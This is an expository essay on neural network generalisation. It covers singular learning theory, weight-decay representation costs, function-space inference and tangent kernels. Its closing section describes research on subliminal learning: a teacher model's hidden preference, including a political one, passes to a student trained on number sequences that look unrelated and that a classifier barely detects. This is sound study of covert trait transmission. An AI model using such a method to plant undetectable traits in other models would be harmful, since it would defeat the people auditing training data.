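Even a perfectly measured λ might not explain why neural networks generalise. Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this case in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Skalse argued that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over the weights and its parameter-function map, and that the theory abstracts away from both. The theory can show that the learner will do well relative to its own built-in assumptions, but not that those assumptions suit the problems people care about, which Skalse called "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand".

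Skalse also objected to the theory's reliance on unlimited data. Classical theory already guarantees that any learner with finite capacity will generalise given enough examples. The puzzle is why neural networks generalise from relatively few. Skalse argued that they do so because their parameter-function map strongly favours simple functions and SGD roughly samples from the solutions that fit the data. Skalse was therefore not criticising the theory over the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning.

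In the comments, Murfet distinguished the question of how models with more weights than they seem to need can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Murfet thought singular learning theory came close to answering the first question, subject to doubts about unlimited data and about the relation between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. The theory gave no deep reason why neural networks in particular succeed, but it reduced that question to why networks trained on natural data have low values of L₀, λ and ν.

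Murfet also distinguished λ from Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a function from scratch, while λ measures the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right. One can imagine a learner that needs little information for this refinement near x² and much more near the zero function, even though zero looks simpler.

They agreed on most points. Skalse said Murfet's description of what the theory leaves unexplained was "basically exactly" the criticism in the post. Murfet accepted that some introductions to the theory had misled readers, and had met people who believed it had explained why neural networks generalise. Both expected the theory to be useful for studying phase transitions. Skalse thought low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but wanted an argument for this from the parameter-function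 map. Murfet placed more value on having reduced the problem to λ and ν.

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed the claim that the theory ignores the parameter-function map. Forré pointed out, in a reply someone else posted, that λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map from weights to predictions. Watanabe also proved that the expected error of Bayesian prediction, which averages over the whole posterior, is about λ/n for large n when the model can represent the truth. Forré considers this a satisfying account of Bayesian generalisation, though deep learning researchers usually want to know something else.

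Forré is right that the map affects λ. But the theorems hold for both good and bad maps, so we can't use them to explain why a neural network's map should give low values of λ on real problems. An explanation requires results about particular architectures.

Dmitry Vaintrob defended the theory in the same thread by comparing learning to light, which takes a locally fastest path whether or not that path looks simple. Vaintrob argued that learning bias should be understood in terms of the weights and the loss landscape. Skalse replied that one cannot infer anything about generalisation from the landscape without assumptions about the functions that the weights compute.

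### Checking the polynomial example

Skalse's main example is a learner with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions around it leave the function unchanged, so the learner would prefer x⁴ to the simpler constant. The original version of the example used a different data point, and Murfet was not sure which function had the lower λ in that version.

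The following calculation is original here and does not come from the thread. Suppose that the data cover enough inputs to determine the whole function. The loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. No two coefficients share a weight, so we can find λ for each and add the results:

- **The coefficient that should be 1.** Near any weights whose product is 1, only one direction changes the product to first order, so λ is 1/2.
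- **The coefficients that should be 0.** The loss is the square of a product of weights, such as (θ₂θ₃)². This also has λ = 1/2, however many weights are in the product.

The constant and x⁴ tie, with a total of 5/2 each. They also tie if only the point (1, 1) counts, since that point imposes a single constraint on the weights and gives λ = 1/2 everywhere.

There is still a small difference in Skalse's favour. When the whole function counts and all the weights in the unwanted terms are zero, the logarithmic factor in the volume is (ln 1/ε)¹⁰ for x⁴ but only (ln 1/ε)⁶ for the constant. The volume near x⁴ therefore shrinks slightly more slowly, because of the multiplicity rather than λ.

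A one-weight learner makes Skalse's general point more clearly. This calculation is also original here:

f(x) = (1 − θ³)x²

At θ = 0 the model computes x², and at θ = 1 it computes the zero function. If the target is x², the squared error in the coefficient is θ⁶, so λ = 1/6. If the target is the zero function, the squared error near θ = 1 is about 9(θ − 1)², so λ = 1/2. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the values of θ with squared error below ε span about 0.2 around θ = 0 but only 0.0007 around θ = 1. So x² has about 300 times as much nearby volume as the zero function, even though it is less simple.

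Murfet had said one could imagine this kind of learner. The difference arises because the function changes very slowly as θ moves away from 0. It does not come from the size of the fibres, since every function the learner can compute has exactly one weight setting.

Real networks often have the opposite tendency. One example is a single tanh unit, f(x) = a·tanh(bx). If the target is tanh(x), changing a alters the function differently from changing b, so both weights matter and λ = 1. If the target is zero, the error depends only on the product ab and λ = 1/2. More generally, when a target needs fewer units than the network has, the spare units tend to lower λ.

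Exact results for realistic networks are scarce. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ at singular weight settings, because an earlier formula that covered only non-singular points was sometimes far from the known values. Such results could help explain why λ is low in neural networks, but three-layer networks are much shallower than the models engineers use.

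### Limits of the theory with finite data

In a later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob was more critical of the theory itself. The theory's predictions hold when the number of weights is fixed and the amount of data grows without limit. With many weights, the amount of data needed to guarantee these predictions can be exponentially large.

The predictions also depend on exact redundancy, which a tiny imperfection can remove. For example, the loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding 10⁻⁶w² raises λ to 1/2. The extra term has almost no effect on the volume until ε falls to about 10⁻¹². A learner with n examples can distinguish losses down to about 1/n, so with a million examples it would behave as if λ were still 1/4.

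Vaintrob gives two cases in which singular learning theory's predictions fail. The first is modular addition, where a different theory correctly predicts how a Bayesian network behaves. Each unit's incoming weights act like an independent draw from a fixed distribution, so the free energy depends mainly on the number of units and not on any single minimum. The second is approximating a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory gives a useful answer if some of the matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches different directions) are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks the singular values decline gradually, and Vaintrob reports that the theory then predicts the wrong rate of growth for the free energy. The post omits the detailed calculations for the matrix case.

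Vaintrob still values the experiments, including joint work with Nina Panickssery in which λ̂ differed between networks that had memorised modular addition and networks that had generalised. Physicists would call λ̂ a heat capacity, since it measures how the loss responds to random movement of the weights at a chosen temperature. That response can be informative even when the volume does not follow ε^λ.

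## Translating a penalty on the weights into a penalty on functions

Weight decay adds a penalty λC(θ) to the training loss, where C(θ) is half the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. C changes along a fibre, as the uvx model showed, but it can still influence which function a network learns. A network that minimises the loss and the penalty together must use the cheapest weights for the function it computes, and the cost of those weights depends only on the function. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, call it the representation cost:

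R(f) = inf { C(θ) : f_θ = f }

Weights that minimise the loss plus λC(θ) compute a function that minimises the loss plus λR(f). This equivalence is about the minimum of the objective, which SGD may not reach.

### From squares to absolute values

For f(x) = uvx, let w = uv be the slope. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative,

(u² + v²)/2 ≥ |uv| = |w|

The two sides are equal when |u| = |v|, so R(f) = |w|. A squared penalty on the two weights is therefore an absolute-value penalty on the slope.

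The difference matters most for small slopes. Suppose the loss is (w − a)²/2, so the data alone gives a slope of a, and λ = 0.1. If w is a single weight with the penalty λw²/2, training shrinks every slope by the same proportion, turning 1 into 0.91 and 0.05 into 0.045. If w is the product uv, the penalty subtracts 0.1 from the size of the slope and stops at zero, so 1 becomes 0.9 and 0.05 becomes exactly 0.

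A diagonal network has one such slope for each input, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and computes each wᵢ as a product of D weights. Its representation cost is

R(f) = (D/2) Σ |wᵢ|^(2/D)

Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data, and the data require w₁ + w₂ = 1. With D = 1, the penalty is 0.25 if the slope is divided equally between the inputs and 0.5 if it is all on one input. With D = 2, the penalty is 1 in both cases. With D = 3, it is 1.89 for the equal division and 1.5 for the single input. These functions agree on the training data, but they can differ on a new example where the second input is missing and recorded as zero. The equal division then gives half its usual output, a function that uses only the first input is unaffected, and one that uses only the second outputs zero. A sparse function ignores some inputs completely, which helps if few of them matter and hurts if many matter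 a little.

Matrices follow the same pattern. If W = UVᵀ, the minimum of half the sum of the squared entries of U and V is the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values σᵢ. With L factors, the minimum penalty is proportional to Σ σᵢ^(2/L). As L grows, each nonzero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank of W. A network that computes a low-rank matrix responds to only a few combinations of its inputs. For example, if a table of film ratings has rank two, two numbers per viewer and two per film determine every rating.

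Take the incomplete matrix from the guess-and-check example, with 2 and 4 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second. A weak penalty on the weights fills the gap differently at each depth:

| How the model computes W | Quantity it minimises | Missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | Σ σᵢ² | 0 |
| Product of two | Σ σᵢ | 2 |
| Product of three | Σ σᵢ^(2/3) | 6 |

Only the last answer gives a matrix of rank one. Minimising the nuclear norm often leads to low rank, but it does not here, because the norm is 8.06 for the rank-one matrix and 7 when the missing entry is 2.

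### One hidden layer of ReLU units

In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit contributes a·relu(w(x − b)). This term bends the function at x = b and changes its slope there by a|w|. By the same inequality as before, the cheapest weights for the unit cost |a||w|, which is the size of the bend. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that with no limit on the number of units the cost of the whole function is

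R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral is the total change of slope, counting upward and downward changes alike. The formula gives relu(x) a penalty of 1 and the absolute value of x a penalty of 2. The second term penalises functions that are steep but hardly bend. The line f(x) = x has constant slope, but a network needs two units to represent it, as relu(x) − relu(−x), and its penalty is also 2.

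The number of units does not appear in the formula. A function whose slope rises from 0 to 1 has the same penalty whether it bends once or a hundred times. Savarese and colleagues left the biases out of the penalty, so the positions of the bends do not affect it. They warn that penalising the biases would substantially change the result.

Among all functions that pass through a given set of points, joining neighbouring points with straight lines, with suitable slopes beyond the two ends, always achieves the lowest cost. It is often not the only way. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) fit both of these functions:

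relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2)

2·relu(x − 1.5)

Both functions have a penalty of 2, so weight decay does not favour either, even though at x = 1.5 the first equals 0.5 and the second equals 0. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units on ten points, using very weak weight decay. Both networks reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 but learned visibly different functions.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extended the formula to several inputs, where each unit creases the function along a hyperplane. The penalty adds up the strength of these creases over all positions and directions. Formally, for d inputs, it is the L¹ norm of the Radon transform of the function's Laplacian, with the Laplacian operator raised to the power (d + 1)/2. The Laplacian measures curvature, and the Radon transform adds it up over each hyperplane. The penalty is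 finite for sufficiently smooth functions and for functions with sharp creases in a few directions. Ongie and Parhi describe the irregular functions with a finite penalty as those that vary in only a few directions.

These formulas rely on rescaling ReLU units. For tanh and other activations that can't be rescaled this way, a plain norm of the weights may not give a usable norm on functions. *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) instead weights each unit by a function of its incoming weights and bias, chosen to suit the activation. A weighting that grows faster gives smoother functions.

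### Deeper ReLU networks

Ongie and Parhi proved that weight decay in a ReLU network with L layers of weights induces a penalty on functions that behaves much like the penalty Σ σᵢ^(2/L) on a matrix with singular values σᵢ. Multiplying a function by α multiplies its penalty by |α|^(2/L), and the penalty of a sum is at most the sum of the penalties. With more than two layers of weights and at least two inputs and two outputs, the functions with penalty at most 1 do not form a convex set, so the average of two such functions can have a penalty greater than 1.

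For example, in a linear network with L layers, the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have Σ σᵢ^(2/L) = 1. For their average, diag(0.5, 0.5), the sum is 1 when L = 2, but 1.26 when L = 3 and 1.74 when L = 10. Weight decay therefore penalises the average more than either matrix when the network has more than two layers.

A bound in the same paper suggests how the preference for low rank carries over to ReLU networks. If, over some region of inputs, small changes to the input can move a function's output in k independent directions, then the function's cost in a very deep network is at least about k, however small those movements are. The theorems describe how the cost behaves but don't give a formula for it, such as the total change of slope. Ongie and Parhi also proved that hidden layers as wide as the square of the number of training examples are enough to reach the minimum over all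 functions. For 50,000 images that is 2.5 billion units per layer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this for networks of ordinary width.

Depth also makes steep functions cheap. Doubling the weights in all ten layers of a ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by 1,024 but its penalty by only 4. For example, the function

t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it five times in a row gives a zigzag of 32 segments with slopes of ±32. A network with one hidden layer must pay for the total change of slope, which is 2,048. A network with five hidden layers of two units can repeat t at a cost of at most 91. A sixth application raises the first cost to 8,192 and the second to 111.

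Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, studied a penalty that closes this loophole, the path norm. It multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. For the zigzag it is 6⁵ = 7,776 if we ignore the biases, and each further application multiplies it by six. They proved that when this kind of norm is limited in a ReLU network with one input, extra layers enlarge the set of available functions by at most a fixed factor, whatever the depth. With several inputs, the limit prevents the function from oscillating rapidly along any direction. The well-known ability of deep networks to produce rapid oscillations efficiently thus depends on scaling that compounds from layer to layer, not on repeated nonlinearity alone. Weight decay, which practitioners normally use, penalises that scaling only lightly.

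### Noise and the volume of the fibre

Representation cost considers only the cheapest weights for each function. If training is noisy, the weights wander, and the number of other settings that compute the function also matters. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, analysed this effect for Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient descent in very small steps with random noise of equal strength in every direction. After a long time, the probability density of the weights is proportional to

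exp( −(L(θ) + λC(θ)) / T )

where L is the training loss and the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. The probability of a function comes from adding up this density over its fibre.

The result for a weak penalty depends on whether the noise T or the penalty strength λ goes to zero first. If the noise vanishes first, the weights with the smallest penalty dominate, and the network minimises representation cost among the functions with the lowest loss. If the penalty vanishes while the noise stays, the volume of each function's fibre matters instead. Without a penalty that volume is usually infinite, so Portilheiro and colleagues divide it by the rate at which it diverges. They call the logarithm of this rescaled volume the renormalised entropy, and functions with higher entropy are more probable at the same loss.

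For uvx, this entropy is zero for every slope. We can describe a position on the fibre by a = ½ ln|u/v|, so that a small area du dv equals dw da and the penalty is λ|w|cosh(2a). The penalty becomes comparable to T at a certain distance along each arm of the hyperbola, which leaves a usable length of about

ln( 2T / (λ|w|) )

When λ/T is 10⁻⁶, this length is 14.5 for a slope of 1 and 19.1 for a slope of 0.01, so the smaller slope has an advantage of about 32%. When λ/T is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the advantage is only 2%. As λ/T approaches zero, the advantage and the absolute-value penalty both disappear, and the distribution over slopes depends only on the loss. Small slopes keep some advantage at any realistic penalty.

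Portilheiro and colleagues proved that diagonal networks trained without a penalty approach the same limit, provided the loss is convex in the slopes and eventually rises in every direction. As the weights spread out, their distribution at time t resembles the one for a penalty of strength 1/(2t). The proven rate of convergence is extremely slow, roughly 1/√(ln t).

For a product of two square matrices, W = UVᵀ, the entropy does not cancel. We can replace U by UC and V by V(C⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible matrix C without changing W. If W shrinks some directions, C can stretch further along them before the penalty becomes large. In uvx, this adds a constant to a length that grows without limit. For matrices, it multiplies the volume by a factor that remains after we divide by the common rate. For two-by-two matrices, the factor is the average of 1/‖Wq‖ over all unit vectors q. If the larger singular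 value is 1, the factor is 1 when the smaller one is 1, 2.35 when it is 0.1 and 3.81 when it is 0.01. The volume is therefore larger for matrices close to low rank, even without a penalty on rank.

In 2,048 simulated runs with four-by-four matrices and no penalty, the smaller singular values shifted towards zero as predicted. A prediction from the loss alone did not match the results.

In ReLU networks, the volume can overwhelm the data. Portilheiro and colleagues proved that the network almost certainly computes the zero function as λ → 0 if two conditions hold:

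- **Volume.** The weight settings that compute zero have positive volume. This is true with two or more hidden layers, because the second layer switches off if all its incoming weights are negative. It is also true of networks with biases in their hidden layers.
- **Loss.** Multiplying any nonzero function by a larger and larger constant makes the loss grow without limit, as it does for the squared error averaged over the whole input distribution.

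As the penalty weakens, the noise pushes the weights further from the origin. Almost every nonzero function then has enormous outputs and loss, but a switched-off network outputs zero however large its weights are. In a simulation with three hidden layers and no penalty, more and more of the 512 runs ended up with zero output, and the average loss rose. Portilheiro and colleagues call this "neural heat death".

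The second condition excludes ordinary classifiers that can fit their training sets, because greater confidence then lowers their cross-entropy loss. SGD noise also differs from Langevin noise because its strength depends on direction. Other work that Portilheiro and colleagues cite finds that SGD tends towards particular parts of each fibre. In the uvx model, gradient steps shrink the difference between u² and v², while Langevin noise spreads the weights along the hyperbola. These results give good reason not to equate weak weight decay with minimum representation cost, but they do not predict what SGD will do.

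### The most probable weights and the most probable function

Treating weight decay as a prior raises a related difficulty. Minimising the loss plus a squared penalty is the same as finding the weights with the highest posterior density under a normal prior, but a density depends on the coordinates. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) uses a model in which the height of a bump is h = e^θ and θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Before any data arrive, the most probable θ is 0, which gives a height of 1. The most probable height is e^(−1.44), or about 0.24, because negative values of θ are squeezed into heights between 0 and 1. The distribution is the same in both coordinates, and a suitable choice of coordinates can make any setting the most probable one.

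This problem arises from choosing a single peak of a density. The prior P(f) over labellings avoids it because P(f) consists of probabilities, not densities. A prediction averaged over the whole posterior also avoids it, because the average is the same in either space.

Qiu and colleagues therefore maximise the density of the function:

log p(data | θ) + log p(θ) − ½ log det E[JᵀJ]

J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and E averages over a chosen distribution of inputs. The last term corrects for how much a small box of weights expands when we map it into function space. For the bump, it subtracts θ, which moves the peak of the prior to the correct location, −1.44. The answer no longer depends on the coordinates we use for the weights, but it does depend on the chosen input distribution, which determines how we measure distance between functions.

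For neural networks, this objective usually has solutions that do not depend on the data. Qiu and colleagues proved that the determinant is zero whenever some combination of small weight changes leaves the outputs unchanged, which makes the objective infinite. In the uvx model this happens at every setting of the weights. More generally, if a symmetry of the weights never changes the function, the objective is infinite at any weights that the symmetry leaves unchanged. For example, swapping two hidden units never changes the function, and it leaves the weights unchanged when the units are identical. The objective is therefore infinite for any network with two identical hidden units, however badly it fits the data.

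To repair the objective, they add a small constant ε to the diagonal of the matrix. In the uvx model, the determinant becomes

ε(ε + E[x²](u² + v²))

This is finite, but it varies along the fibre and is smallest where |u| = |v|. The repair therefore brings back some of the dependence on weights that the method was meant to remove. L-MAP, an approximation for large networks that needs less computation, penalises the average squared change in the outputs when the weights move slightly at random. It is close to a sharpness penalty, and it finds flatter minima.

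Maximising the function's density gave lower test error and less overfitting than maximising the density of the weights on artificial data, when the prior and the noise level were exactly right. Assuming ten times too much noise made it underfit badly, and choosing inputs from too narrow a range also worsened its performance.

L-MAP had lower error than ordinary training on seven of eight standard regression datasets. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, L-MAP raised accuracy from 96.3% to 96.4%, which is within the margin of error, and reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 2.6% to 2.1%. Qiu and colleagues question how much dependence on coordinates matters in practice, since researchers developed current architectures and training methods using the usual coordinates.

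### Infinite divergences with priors on functions

Another option is to choose the prior on functions directly. A Gaussian process, for example, can express the belief that a function is smooth without mentioning weights. The exact posterior is usually too hard to compute with a neural network, so researchers use variational inference, which searches a manageable family of distributions Q for the best approximation. With a prior P, it maximises

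E_Q[log p(data | f)] − KL(Q‖P)

The KL divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to any set of functions that has probability zero under P. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) proved that the divergence is infinite for essentially all the usual neural networks when P is a Gaussian process that is not restricted to a finite number of basis functions.

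A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, shows why. Its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are (w, 2w, 3w), which always lie on one line in three-dimensional space. The Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole space and gives the line probability zero. A network with a million weights has the same problem once we evaluate it at more than a million inputs. Every choice of Q then scores minus infinity, so we cannot use the objective to rank them. A network may still approximate a Gaussian process well, as Burt and colleagues point out, but the KL divergence is the wrong way to measure how well.

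The divergence can be infinite even when the prior is also defined by a network. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this happens if the prior and the approximation have different widths and both spread their probability smoothly over the weights. If they share an architecture, the divergence between functions is at most the divergence between weights, and it can be much smaller. For example, it is zero for two distributions over weights that differ only by a permutation of the hidden units.

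An earlier method by Sun and colleagues compared Q and P only on random finite sets of inputs. This can keep the objective finite, but it understates the true divergence, which is the largest value over all finite sets. Burt and colleagues tested the method on linear models, where they could calculate the exact answer, and found that it overfitted.

Later methods each gave up either the standard KL divergence or a free choice of prior over functions. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) replaced the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, and so departed from the standard Bayesian objective. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) kept the KL divergence finite by taking the prior over functions from a distribution over the same network's weights. *Regularized KL-Divergence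 for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) kept Gaussian-process priors but used a regularised KL divergence. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) returned to a prior on the weights and added a penalty that is always finite, based on a Gaussian process's density at a finite number of points.

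Sampling from the posterior instead of approximating it has a similar problem. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) notes that samplers designed for a fixed number of dimensions often get worse as one describes the function at more points, unless their steps preserve a suitable reference distribution. Even where the divergence is finite, it may be impractical to compute because the density of a network's prior over functions rarely has a usable formula. Variational implicit processes, which *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) discusses, avoid needing the formula by drawing a limited number of functions from the prior and working with linear combinations of them.

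## Predicting how a network will change under further training

A network's test error depends only on the function it computes, but the effect of further training also depends on its weights. To predict that effect, we need to know how a step in parameter space changes the function.

### From weight steps to output changes

Suppose a network with one output trains by gradient descent in very small steps. Each weight θ_p then moves at the rate −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ_p, where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate

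df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) ℓ′ᵢ

where

K(x, x′) = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂θ_p · ∂f(x′)/∂θ_p

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) derived this equation and named K the neural tangent kernel. K measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. It differs from the Gaussian-process kernel of an untrained network.

For f(x) = uvx, the kernel is (u² + v²)xx′. The parameter settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute f(x) = x. If we train each on the example x = 1, y = 2, with half the squared error as the loss, their slopes initially rise at rates of 2 and 100.01. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 takes the slope from 1 to 1.02 in the first case and to 2.0002 in the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the slopes become 1.21 and 11.01. We therefore can't predict from the function alone whether a step will barely change the network, fit the new example or badly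 overshoot it.

### When the kernel stays fixed

The derivatives in K depend on the weights, so the kernel usually changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width if the sum entering each unit is divided by the square root of the number of units in the layer below. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. The current function and this fixed kernel then determine how training will change the function, so we can predict the change without tracking the weights.

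A rough calculation shows why the kernel changes little in a wide network. Suppose the network adds up the contributions of 10,000 hidden units and divides the sum by √10,000 = 100. To change the output by 1, each contribution needs to change by only about 0.01 if they all move in a helpful direction. The kernel is an average over the units, so it also changes by only about 0.01. If the network divided the sum by 10,000 instead, each contribution would have to change by about 1, and the kernel would change substantially.

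With a fixed kernel and squared error, the error splits into independent components, each of which shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel. By the time a component with λ = 10 has shrunk to 1% of its initial size, one with λ = 0.1 is still at more than 95%. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this is why stopping early can help, since the network learns the components with large eigenvalues first and may fit noise in the others later.

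Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training "lazy" when the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. They showed that lazy training comes from the scale of the model and not from width as such. For a single example, training is lazy if

|f − y| · ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

is much less than 1, where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. In the uvx model at x = 1, this is |uv − y|/(u² + v²). For the new target y = 2, it is 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1). Training in small steps until the slope reaches 2 doubles the kernel in the first case, from 2 to 4, but raises it only from 100.01 to 100.07 in the second.

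Lazy training also has an exact description in parameter space. *Neural Tangents*, a 2019 paper on software for infinitely wide networks, presents the kernel and the linear approximation in the weights as dual views of the same limit. So even where function space is sufficient, the choice between the two descriptions is a matter of convenience.

When the kernel changes, the hidden units adapt to the data, which researchers call feature learning. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional image classifiers got worse as training became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. They think lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. If they are right, the fixed-kernel theory leaves out much of what makes neural networks useful.

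### One starting function and two ways to generalise

In the uvx example, both networks eventually learn the same slope, and only their speed differs. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model in which the size of the initial weights also changes the function that training finally reaches:

f(x) = Σᵢ (aᵢ² − bᵢ²)xᵢ

Every weight starts at the same value α, so the function starts at zero whatever α is. Suppose there are two inputs and a single training example, x = (2, 1) with y = 2. Gradient descent in small steps multiplies aᵢ by e^(s·xᵢ) and divides bᵢ by the same factor, where s grows until the network fits the example. The coefficient of input i is then

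α²(e^(2s·xᵢ) − e^(−2s·xᵢ))

and the first coefficient is e^(2s) + e^(−2s) times the second. If α is large, a tiny s is enough to fit the example, so the ratio stays near 2 and the coefficients end near (0.8, 0.4). If α is very small, s has to be large, the first coefficient far outgrows the second, and they end near (1, 0).

| Starting value of every weight | Learned coefficients | Prediction at (0, 1) |
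|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.800, 0.400) | 0.400 |
| 1 | (0.803, 0.394) | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | (0.952, 0.097) | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.010 |

All four networks start from the same function and fit the same example perfectly. Their initial kernels differ only in the constant factor 8α². If the kernels stayed fixed, that factor would change only the speed of training. The networks' predictions differ because the kernel changes shape during training when the weights start small.

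Woodworth and colleagues proved that, among all the coefficients that fit the data, training from very large initial weights finds those with the smallest sum of squares, while training from very small initial weights finds those with the smallest sum of absolute values. If only r of the d inputs affect the answer, training requires on the order of r log d examples with small initial weights, but on the order of d with large ones.

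The small-weight limit can be hard to reach. If the training example were x = (1.1, 1) with y = 1.1, the two inputs would be nearly interchangeable, and the initial weights would have to be about 10⁻¹¹ to reduce the second coefficient to 0.01. Weights this small also make training very slow, because the gradients are tiny near zero. In experiments with deep networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initialisations lie right at the edge of the lazy regime, where one might hope to avoid both problems.

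Woodworth and colleagues showed that gradient descent finds the fitting weights closest to where it started in ordinary linear regression, but that this is only approximately true here, so it does not fully explain these results. Starting with small weights is also not equivalent to using weight decay. If each coefficient is a difference of D-th powers, with D at least 3, the representation cost shows that weight decay favours sparser functions as D grows, but the limit of small initial weights still minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

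The balance between initial weights matters as well as their size. For products uᵢvᵢ, *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) found that making one factor much larger than the other pushes the network towards lazy training, as with (10, 0.1) above. When the true function was sparse, balanced initial weights gave the lowest test error. Weight decay or large learning rates can erase these effects, as they did in Das and colleagues' ResNets, so the initial weights matter most when training uses neither.

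### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Their basic experiment, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, works as follows:

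1. Give a model a system prompt (standing instructions) to love a particular animal. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a model without the prompt.

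Van der Weijden and colleagues used 10,000 sequences per student. They confirmed the effect for animals and tried other preferences. In one case, students based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of their answers, compared with 0.06% for the controls. A simple classifier they trained to tell the sequences of a teacher with a panda preference from control sequences did barely better than chance.

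Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the shared weights and Δ the small change that turned them into the teacher. On any input x, the teacher's output differs from the original by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs under squared error, its weights move by

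η Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with Δ is η Σₓ ‖J(x)Δ‖², which cannot be negative. If the teacher was made by a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step therefore cannot raise that loss to first order, whatever inputs the student trains on.

The theorem does not determine how much of the trait the student acquires. For example, a teacher and student might both start as the network f(x) = u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), with two inputs, one hidden unit and all three weights equal to 1. If the teacher learns a higher output on (1, 0), its output on (0, 1) also rises, because both outputs depend on u. A student that copies the teacher only on (0, 1) then raises its output on (1, 0) by half as much as on (0, 1). If the student's weights are instead (u, v₁, v₂) = (10, 0.1, 0.1), it starts from the same function but raises its output on (1, 0) by a ten-thousandth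 as much as on (0, 1). With weights (0.1, 10, 10), it raises both outputs by almost the same amount. So a shared starting point guarantees the direction of transfer, but a student with a different starting point can sometimes acquire more of the trait.

The theorem also covers only a single step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% by chance.

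At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient for digit classification. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. Removing the part of the student's gradient that improved digit classification cut accuracy to 10.1% and hardly affected how well the student copied the extra outputs. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem also operates over many steps, at least in a small network.

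### Subliminal learning in different models and training setups

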